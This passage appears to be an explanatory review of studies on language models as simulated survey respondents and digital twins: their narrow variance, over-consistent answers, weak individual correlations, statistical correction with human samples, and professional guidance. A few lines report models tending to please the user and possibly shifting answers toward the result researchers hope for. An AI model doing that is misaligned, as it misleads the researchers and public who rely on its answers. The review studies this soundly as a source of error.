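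Figures for a group should also be consistent with figures for its subgroups. If 60 per cent of younger women and 40 per cent of older women support a policy, and the two groups are equally large, then 50 per cent of women support it. Real survey data always satisfy this, because the overall and subgroup figures come from the same people. A model's answers when prompted with "a woman" don't have to match its combined answers for younger and older women, and *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), which uses the 2020 ANES, finds that models often give inconsistent results at different levels.

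### When the persona decides the answer

Suchecki and Florès suggest an explanation for both the narrow spread and the exaggerated groups. Part of a person's answer follows from facts such as age, country and values. The rest comes from things like personal history, mood and carelessness. They suspect that a model reproduces the predictable part, often too strongly, and leaves out most of the rest.

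To test this, they gave the models 31 facts about each ESS participant: the country, nine circumstances such as age and health, and 21 personal values. They then used regression to measure how well the same facts predicted the real and the simulated answers. The table gives the average results as shares of the human variance.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona predicts | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
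| Remaining variance | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Gemini's total variance is not far below the human figure, so a check on spread alone would have found little wrong. But the profile explains most of the variance in Gemini's answers and less than a fifth of the variance in people's. As a result, simulated respondents with the same profile usually agree, even though real people with the same profile often disagree.

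The models rely most on facts about the persona that resemble the question. On a question about personal responsibility for reducing climate change, the value "caring for nature" accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25 per cent in people's. Country was a better predictor of people's answers. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced more variation in answers than real people showed in total.

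Human answers contain random error, which makes them harder to predict and could explain part of the gap. Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for random error to explain the gap, it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers to a typical question.

Asking a model the same question again doesn't restore the missing differences either. GPT-5-mini's answers varied between runs, but this variation was only 12 per cent of the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain. The prompt may have strengthened the effect, since the researchers always listed the 21 values last, just before the question.

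### Answers that agree too well

When simulated respondents lack individual quirks, their answers also become too consistent with one another. Suppose each item on a six-item scale has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from the trait the items share and 0.7 is specific to the item. Any two items then correlate at .30, and Cronbach's alpha is .72. If a simulation keeps the shared 0.3 but cuts the specific part to 0.2, each item's standard deviation drops to 0.71, the correlation rises to .60, and alpha rises to .90. The data look more reliable because the simulation has lost real variation specific to each item. A narrower spread alone doesn't raise the correlations, because shrinking all the differences in proportion leaves every correlation unchanged.

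In the Lithuanian audit, alpha was higher than in the human data for 79 per cent of the combinations of model and subscale, with a median increase of .05. Related subscales, such as vigour and dedication at work, were also harder to tell apart in the simulated data. By a standard test, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33 per cent in the human data.

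Suchecki and Florès compared answers on different topics by estimating how many independent dimensions the 15 questions amount to. For 15 questions, their measure reduces to:

effective dimensions = 15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation between questions)

The number of effective dimensions is 15 if no two answers are related and 1 if all of them rise and fall together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. These figures imply a typical correlation between two questions of about .20 in people and .37 in the models. The models answered each question in a separate conversation, so the higher correlation didn't come from matching earlier answers. More likely, the models drew on the same few values for many questions.

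Over-consistent answers can lead to false conclusions about what causes what. Among the Lithuanian employees, those with better attitudes to change at work were more engaged, and those who were more engaged rated their own performance higher. Multiplying the strengths of these two links, 0.42 and 0.39, gives an indirect effect of attitudes on performance of 0.16. Nearly all the models got the direction of this effect right, but the median model's indirect effect was 0.42, more than twice as strong.

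Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven chains of this kind that had no detectable effect in people. When they pooled the models' answers, four of the seven were significant. Pooling creates a very large sample, in which tiny effects become significant, so the results for single models are more informative. The median model produced a significant effect on two of the seven.

The researchers also fitted a regression to each model's simulated data, predicting performance from attitudes and engagement, and tested it on real employees. Regressions fitted to data from other real employees explained 28 per cent of the variance in performance. Those fitted to simulated data had an average R² of −.14, worse than predicting the mean for everyone, though for four of the 37 models they did as well as those fitted to real data.

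The results on response bias are better. In the Lithuanian data, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models that the researchers tested repeatedly, as they do in people but not across Meyer and colleagues' default models. On average, acquiescence was only 0.24 human standard deviations higher than in people. The study used work questionnaires, not the Big Five, but its results support the idea that a persona gives a model some content to base its answers on.

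### Combinations of answers that no person gives

Suppose the same half of a population wants both lower taxes and lower public spending, and the other half wants neither. A simulation might have half its respondents want only lower taxes and the other half want only lower spending. The percentages for both questions would be right, but no simulated respondent would have a combination of views that exists in the population.

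Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure that detects this. They treat each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point, so people who answer alike are close together. They find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated respondent and take the 95th percentile of these distances. They then divide it by the 95th percentile of the distances between real people and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as a second sample of people would.

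They tested six models on two surveys of Americans, the WVS and the 2024 ANES, and compared them with two statistical methods. One draws each answer independently from the real distribution for that question. The other, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how pairs of answers are related.

| | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
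| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models after correction | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

For the last row, the researchers adjusted the simulated answers until the distribution for every question matched the human one. The models then did better than drawing each answer separately, so they had captured some real connections between answers, but a gap remained. Generating 10,000 respondents for every 100 people reduced the gap in the unadjusted answers but did not close it for any of the three models tested this way.

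Llama 3.3 70B's simulated respondents stayed close to typical people, and none resembled the unusual people in the real data. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 nano also produced simulated respondents unlike anyone in the survey.

The statistical methods had an advantage because they used the real answers, which the models never saw. The models also saw at most three of a respondent's earlier answers. Showing them the full history reduced the gap in every case, and switching to a stronger model reduced it in most, but no model did better than the copula. The Lithuanian audit found a similar result with a copula fitted only to employees outside the simulated group. On a combined score, the copula reached .82 and the best of the 37 models .81, compared with .89 for the real answers of the simulated employees.

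### Does a twin answer like its person?

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data about one real person, so researchers can compare the two directly. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions, including 279 on personality. In the first results, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' accuracy on questions held back from them was about .72. That is about 88% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers in a retest.

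Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, set a harder test. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and gave their twins the same questions. Accuracy here is:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person / length of the scale)

A one-point miss on a scale from 1 to 5 gives an accuracy of .75. The next table compares twins with simpler alternatives. The last column shows the chance that, of two randomly chosen people, the one with the higher real answer also has the higher simulated one. If answers are normally distributed, that chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

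| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Correlation with the person | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | .629 | .00 | 50% |
| Nothing about the person | .734 | .08 | 53% |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .15 | 55% |
| Answers to over 500 questions | .748 | .20 | 56% |

An accuracy of .748 is only slightly better than the .734 reached by a model with no information about the person. The correlations are more informative. By that measure, the full twins did better than the alternatives, but they put two people in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other settings. The highest correlation they found was .23.

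Extra information can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the extra information might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point on average, but only the second pair's answers are in the right order.

The twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of demographic personas, and even of a model with no persona, than to those of the people they simulated. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to favour that answer. Similarly, when Suchecki and Florès compared personas with the people they were based on, the personas reported more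 interest in politics and a stronger sense of responsibility for the climate. Social desirability bias can therefore persist when a model answers as a real person.

Random error in people's answers limits how well any digital twin can predict them, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out, but it can't explain correlations this low. If people's answers correlate at .70 with their own answers two weeks later, a perfect prediction of their stable views would still correlate at √.70, or about .84, with their answers on any one occasion.

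Ordinary regression also predicts people's answers better than language models given the same kind of information, although it must first be fitted to real answers. In Suchecki and Florès's ESS data, the personas' answers correlated with those of the people they simulated at .28 for Gemini and .26 for GPT-5-mini, while a regression on the same 31 facts reached .44. In Chuyao Wang's study, the correlation within countries was at most .03, compared with .21 for a regression on five demographic facts. One of Wang's two models also gave largely different answers on a second run, and 95 per cent of its variation within countries was random. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to larger models.

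Some studies report much higher correlations because they calculate them differently. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated them both ways with Twin-2K-500. When they compared people with their twins on one question at a time, most correlations were below .30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The correlations were medium to large when they instead compared each person's answers across questions with those of the person's twin. High correlations of this second kind are easy to get because, as with GPT-4's invented personas, answers that rate good qualities above bad ones will correlate with almost anybody's.

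Twins also make too few human mistakes. In one task, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing a misleading figure, which usually pulls their guesses towards it. Twins run on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, 99.95 per cent of the time. Their answers therefore showed almost none of the variation found among real people, who differ in how much they know and how easily a number sways them.

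Zhang and Ma also tested which information helps a twin answer a Big Five questionnaire. Answers to psychologically related questions worked nearly as well as the full record, while demographic facts worked much worse. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the five groups of items whatever information it received. But in every comparison with people, some items were more or less strongly tied to their trait in the twins. More than half of the items differed significantly, often with a stronger tie in the twins, and the differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness. The same neuroticism score can therefore mean something slightly different for a twin than for its person.

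## When can simulated answers count as evidence, and what reduces the bias?

How accurate simulated answers need to be depends on the consequences of an error. A simulated survey that is off by ten percentage points can still help a researcher spot a useless question, but a health department can't use it to measure how many people smoke.

| Use | What happens if the simulated answers are wrong |
|---|---|
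| Piloting a questionnaire | The researcher keeps a weak question or drops a good one |
| Generating hypotheses | The researcher runs a study that finds nothing, or skips one that would have found something |
| Estimating a population figure | A false number reaches the public, with no human data to expose it |
| Testing a causal claim | Others act on an effect that people don't show |
| Speaking for a group that nobody asked | Decisions rest on views the group may not hold, and its members had no chance to object |

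When researchers use simulated answers to pilot a study or search for hypotheses, real people still take part in the main study, and their answers can expose many of the simulation's mistakes. The other uses lack this safeguard unless the researcher adds one.

### Piloting a questionnaire

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested this use in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using a yearly survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, they gave GPT-4.1 a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026. The researchers registered its predictions in July 2026, before any of the 1,161 residents in the new wave had answered, so the model could not have memorised their answers.

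A researcher with too many candidate questions mainly needs to know how they compare, so Bafna and colleagues ranked the 22 questions in several ways. The table gives the rank correlations between the model's rankings and the human rankings. The last column shows how well two random halves of the human sample agreed, which indicates how much of the human ranking was stable enough to predict.

| Questions ranked by | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
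|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | .71 | .98 |
| Variance of the answers | .31 | .92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | .88 | .88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | .68 | .87 |
| Gap between full-time employed and unemployed | .57 | .55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | .08 | .35 |

The simulation would have done well at identifying questions that separate city from county residents. It would have done poorly at identifying questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, and a pilot is meant largely to find those. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed on these local topics, so there was little to predict in the last row.

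The model predicted mean answers much better than two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 data, which reached correlations of only .22 and .19. Its typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some errors were far larger. For example, it predicted that 64 per cent of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when 37.5 per cent had. Because there were only 22 questions, the model's correlation for the means could plausibly be anywhere from .34 to .90.

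Researchers can also use simulated respondents to find mechanical faults in a questionnaire. They run a draft through a model to look for broken skip patterns and unexpected loops. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes this use. It was written by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters. The accuracy of the answers hardly matters for this purpose. If a persona reports having no car and the next question is about the cost of petrol, the routing is wrong whatever real people would have answered.

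### Looking for hypotheses

A researcher can also simulate many possible experiments and run only the promising ones with people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, consider this less risky than replacing people with simulations, but they warn about false positives. They cite a simulated replication of 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, with the right direction and statistical significance. They also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

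Suppose that 10 of a researcher's 100 ideas are right, and that one model has both of those rates. It will flag about 8 of the 10 right ideas and 75 of the 90 wrong ones. About 10 per cent of the flagged ideas are right, the same share as before the simulation.

Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better. In a set of 70 American survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at about .85 with the real ones, although the predictions were too large on average. A researcher who plans to test only the top few ideas doesn't need the sizes to be right. Hullman and colleagues add that such a ranking is less precise than it looks, especially when the real effects are small. In one project with 12 simulated effects, the model got the direction right for 10, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

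### The argument over substitution

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue for going further. They identify five problems, all of which they think are solvable: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular groups, a tendency to please the user, reaching answers in ways people don't, and failure in unfamiliar situations. Most studies have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy, and companies train their models to be helpful assistants, not to imitate people. Even so, GPT-4 predicted the results of the 70 experiments better than members of the public did. After adjustment for measurement error, its predictions had a correlation of .91 with the results, compared with .84 for the public's.

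Anthis and colleagues also point to simulated people built from interviews with 1,052 Americans. The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This ratio should be compared with the ratio for a model given no information about the person, because in the study by Peng and colleagues a digital twin was barely more accurate than such a model.

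For now, Anthis and colleagues endorse using simulated answers only in pilot and exploratory studies. They hope that complete simulated studies will eventually help researchers who can't afford participants or whose questions no experiment could test, such as the effects of a large change in government policy. They also asked for predictions registered in advance, which Bafna and colleagues have since supplied.

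Opponents of replacing human participants with models have objections beyond accuracy. A 2024 review by William Agnew and others, quoted by Anthis and colleagues, concluded that proposals to replace participants "ignore and ultimately conflict with foundational values of work with human participants". Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri argue that what a model can reveal about people is limited by whose writing it was trained on. They also fear that researchers will come to focus on questions that can be studied with models and mistake those questions for the whole field.

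More fundamentally, Rothschild and colleagues argue that a simulated answer is an estimate of what someone might say, while a survey answer is an observation of what someone did say. Better models can make the estimate more accurate, but they don't turn it into an observation. A council that simulates its residents' views on a new road hasn't consulted them, even if every simulated answer is correct.

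Simulation would save the most money on groups that are expensive to reach, but Rothschild and colleagues expect models to do worse on these groups because they also tend to be poorly documented. Simulated answers are therefore hardest to defend when they stand in for a group that nobody surveyed. The researcher has no answers from the group to check the simulation against, and the training text may contain more writing about the group than by it.

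### Why looking human isn't enough

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to deal with a model's errors. The first is to change the prompt, the model or its training until the answers resemble people's, and then use the simulation on new questions without human data. The second is to leave the errors in and correct for them statistically with a human sample.

Repair alone can't support a conclusion about people if the model's training data includes the study materials or similar ones, because the model's success on known studies will then overstate how well it does on new ones. Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't check this for the leading models.

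The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose that supporters of two parties each give $50 to charity on average, but a model predicts $55 for one party and $45 for the other. If the parties are equally large, its average error is zero. It has still created a $10 difference that doesn't exist. In a regression with one explanatory variable, the size of this distortion is:

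bias = covariance of the variable with the model's error / variance of the variable

Here the party variable is 0 or 1, its variance is 0.25 and the covariance is 2.5, which gives the $10.

Even highly accurate labels can produce biased estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were right 90 per cent of the time, yet a regression on them was off by about 30 per cent. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

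In an experiment, the same problem arises when the errors differ between the treatment and control conditions. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a model might infer what result the researchers hope for and shift its answers towards it, which would create a false effect. To be sure that the errors are harmless, a researcher needs human answers to the same question, and then has little reason to rely on the simulated answers alone.

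### Correcting the answers with a human sample

Simulated figures are often in the right region but not accurate enough to publish. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what buyers would pay for storage and memory were 64 to 90 per cent of the human figures. Statistical correction uses a small number of human answers to measure an error like this and remove it:

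corrected mean = model's mean for everyone + (people's mean − model's mean for the same people)

Suppose a model simulates how 10,000 people would each answer one item on a scale from 1 to 5, and its answers average 3.85. A random 200 of these people also answer the item themselves. Their answers average 3.40, while the model's answers for the same 200 average 3.90. The corrected estimate is 3.85 + (3.40 − 3.90), or 3.35.

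The model's predictions averaged half a point too high for the 200 people whose real answers are known, so the correction subtracts half a point from its average for all 10,000. The corrected estimate is a little below the 200 people's real average of 3.40 because the model predicted slightly higher answers for them than for the full 10,000. They may be a slightly high-scoring sample.

This simple version trusts the model's differences between people completely. Prediction-powered inference, a more flexible method, adds a weight, λ:

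estimate = people's mean − λ × (model's mean for the same people − model's mean for everyone)

With λ at 1, the estimate is again 3.35. With λ at 0, the model has no influence and the estimate is 3.40. When there are many simulated answers, the best λ is r times the standard deviation of the human answers, divided by that of the simulated ones, where r is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the people it simulates. If the two standard deviations are equal and r is .3, the best λ is .3 and the estimate is about 3.39.

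### How much the simulated answers add

With the best weight and many simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is 1 − r² times what it would be with the human answers alone. A survey of n people is then as precise as a survey of n/(1 − r²) people without simulated answers.

| Correlation between model and people | 200 people are worth about |
|---|---|
| .2 | 210 |
| .3 | 220 |
| .5 | 270 |
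| .7 | 390 |
| .9 | 1,050 |

The wrong weight can make the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone, though the estimate still has no systematic bias. If r is .3, both sets of answers vary equally and λ is 1, the variance is 2 × (1 − .3), or 1.4, times that of the human sample alone. The 200 people then give only as much precision as about 143 would without the model.

In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 per cent. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applied the method to two large surveys, using 100 human answers, and found a gain of at most 14 per cent. Gains of this size imply a correlation of about .35 between simulated and human answers.

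The correlations found for digital twins and detailed personas are lower still. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of .28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would make 200 people as informative as 217. Their regression reached .44 without a language model, which would make 200 people as informative as 248. Online panels are fairly cheap, so recruiting another 20 or 50 people may be easier than building the simulation. The method is more attractive where each human answer is expensive, as in a medical trial.

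The correction also relies on assumptions, but a researcher can do more to meet them. The 200 people must come from the same population as the 10,000, or the researcher must reweight them to match it. If they are all students, the correction estimates the model's error for students and applies it to everyone. The model must not have learned from the answers used to correct it. The sample must also be large enough to measure the error reliably.

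Correcting the mean of simulated answers doesn't correct other estimates, such as a regression coefficient or the difference between two groups. A researcher who wants one of those has to apply the correction method to it directly, with human data that can estimate it. The corrected figure still estimates only what people would have answered, so if people exaggerate how conscientious they are, even a perfect correction preserves the exaggeration.

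In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) turn simulated answers into a range of plausible population values. They limit how many simulated answers count, because treating thousands of them as independent people makes the range far too narrow.

### Finding where the error comes in

Repairing the simulation can still help, because the statistical correction is more useful when the model predicts people better. Knowing which stage of the simulation causes the error makes it easier to choose a repair.

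Survey researchers have long sorted errors under a scheme called total survey error. Some errors concern who answers. The list used to draw the sample may leave out part of the population, the sample may differ from the population by chance, or some people may refuse to take part. Other errors concern the answers themselves, as when a question measures the wrong thing or someone codes a reply incorrectly. According to Suchecki and Florès, Sen and colleagues adapted this scheme to simulations in a 2026 framework called total simulated survey error, which traces errors to the stages of a simulation's design.

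A set of personas drawn from social media leaves out people who never post. In the Korean study, the model treated "short-form OTT service" as paid streaming, a measurement error that adding more personas would not have reduced.

Sen and colleagues tried their framework on voting in the 2024 American election. Of the design choices they examined, adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology to the persona had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. But those attitudes are closely related to the vote itself, and a researcher can only get them by asking people.

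### Personas with lasting differences

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tried to reduce the excessive correlation between simulated respondents' opinions. In their simulations of Americans, opinions on unrelated issues correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as in real people. The highest ratio came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model they tested.

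The usual remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model to avoid stereotypes, or add a life story. These lower the correlations mainly by making the answers more random. When the same Qwen personas answered twice, their consistency was only 33 to 59 per cent of what people showed over ten days.

Bang and colleagues instead give each persona fixed traits of its own. The prompt describes how closely the persona follows politics, which values matter to it, and on which issues it departs from its party's line. Personas with little interest in politics depart from it more often, as uninterested voters do. They then exaggerate the model's preferences between answer options, so that a 60–40 preference becomes about 94–6 and the persona answers more consistently. Finally, they adjust the answers to match the real percentages for each party.

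In one survey simulated with Qwen, the correlations between questions differed from the human ones by an error of 1.68 with this method. The error was 2.24 to 2.54 for the other personas when the researchers made them similarly consistent, and 1.10 for a second human sample. The method therefore removed about half of the gap between the best alternative and real people. At equal consistency, it also had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. The improvement for GPT-6.1-Sol was only partial.

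The adjustment uses real percentages for the questions being simulated, so the method can't replace the survey that supplies them. It might help someone who has only a pollster's published tables and wants to explore how the answers could be related.

### Personas from shopping and film reviews

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether records of people's behaviour make better personas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote descriptions of people from their purchases, film reviews or answers to other surveys. It then answered new questions as 30 of these personas for each demographic group. The table shows the results for the GSS. The error is the percentage of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution.

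| Information given to the model | Error |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 16.9 |
| One demographic fact, such as sex | 15.1 |
| Persona from shopping history | 16.3 |
| Persona from film reviews | 16.9 |
| Persona from answers to other surveys | 16.7–19.2 |

One demographic fact worked better than any of these richer personas, partly because the model had to guess each person's age, sex and other demographics from the records and often put people in the wrong group. Sorting the personas by their real demographics reduced the error for two of the other surveys to 15.4 and 15.9, still slightly worse than the single fact.

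Personas built from the GSS itself did better. When the model saw 80 per cent of the questions and people's real demographics, its errors on the remaining questions were 11.1, 13.9 and 15.3 across three splits of the questions. With the single fact, they were 13.1, 14.7 and 16.9. The gain is consistent but small, given that the researcher has already asked people four fifths of the survey. Lee and colleagues advise against using personas from unrelated data as a drop-in replacement for real respondents.

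### Training on earlier surveys

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, here the answers to an earlier survey. Bafna and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the 2024 or the 2025 wave of the Baltimore survey and repeated their test.

| Questions ranked by | No fine-tuning | Trained on 2025 | Trained on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | .71 | .69 | .64 |
| Variance of the answers | .31 | .44 | .43 |
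| Gap between city and county residents | .88 | .89 | .75 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | .08 | .11 | .54 |

Both versions ranked the questions by variance somewhat better than the original model did, although their answers still varied too little. Neither ranked the means better. The large improvement on political differences appeared with only one training set, and the human ranking was unreliable there, so the improvement may be luck.

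### Trying many prompts and reporting one

Each repair gives researchers more versions of a simulation to choose from. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, by Jamie Cummins, measures how much the choice matters. It compares 252 reasonable ways to simulate 85 real people's answers to two psychological scales. They differ in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the items appeared together or separately.

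The versions differed widely in how well they ranked the participants, matched the spread of their answers, and reproduced the correlation between the scales. A version that did well on one of these often did badly on another. Cummins then tried 66 ways of rerunning the final test from Argyle and colleagues' original silicon-sample study. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of association ranged from .23 to .84, so a researcher using a defensible method could have reported either a clear success or a failure.

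Choosing the best version also makes a simulation look better than it is. Suppose none of 252 versions could rank 85 people better than chance. Their correlations with the real scores would scatter around zero with a standard error of about .11, and if the versions were independent, the best would reach about .30. Real versions resemble one another, so the best correlation would probably be lower, but it could still look like a modest success.

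A researcher can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one part of the human data and testing it on another. Bafna and colleagues went further and fixed the model, prompt, predictions and analysis before the human answers existed. When several versions are equally reasonable, an honest report gives the range of results across all of them.

### What professional guidance requires

AAPOR's members amended their code of ethics in June 2026 to cover simulated answers. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) defines respondents as human beings and bars the use of "poll" and "survey" to describe data created by AI. Researchers who include simulated cases must identify them and explain how they generated them. They must also report the number of human responses, what they used AI for, and how they checked its output.

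The code sets no standard of accuracy, so a researcher can label a simulation correctly, describe it in full and still publish a badly wrong figure.

Rothschild and colleagues also give advice on quality, though their report expresses the task force's views and not necessarily the association's. They ask whether a model is doing the intended task, how accurately it does so, whether reasonable changes to the prompt alter the result, and whether repeating the work gives the same result. Of three uses, they rank simulated pretesting as the least risky, filling in missing answers as riskier, and replacing people as the riskiest. Even researchers who replace most respondents should ideally include some real ones.

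Courtney Kennedy of the Pew Research Center says that Pew doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why that site leaves simulated polls out of its polling averages. Commercial interest is nevertheless growing. The survey company Qualtrics announced in March 2026 that clients could combine simulated and human panels, a month after a start-up called Simile raised $100 million to predict human behaviour.

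### Questions to ask about a study

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) makes the validation a study needs depend on how its authors intend to use the answers. Someone reading a study based on simulated respondents can ask:

- How many people answered the same questions, and when? Without any human answers, a simulation can suggest ideas but can't support a population figure.
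- Could the model have seen the results in training? The best protection is a prediction registered before anyone collected the human data.
- How many models and prompts did the researchers try? They should report all the results, or test their chosen version on human data that played no part in the choice.
- Did the simulation beat a simple alternative, such as last year's figure or a regression?
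- Does the check match the claim? A good match on averages doesn't support a claim about correlations, differences between groups, or what one person thinks.
- In a personality study, do the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items give similar scores when the researchers score them separately?
- Does the margin of error reflect the number of people, and not the number of simulated answers?
- Do the authors name the exact version of the model, and did they run it again later? Companies update their models without notice, and a new version may answer differently.
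- If the study makes a claim about a particular group, how many of its members did the researchers ask?
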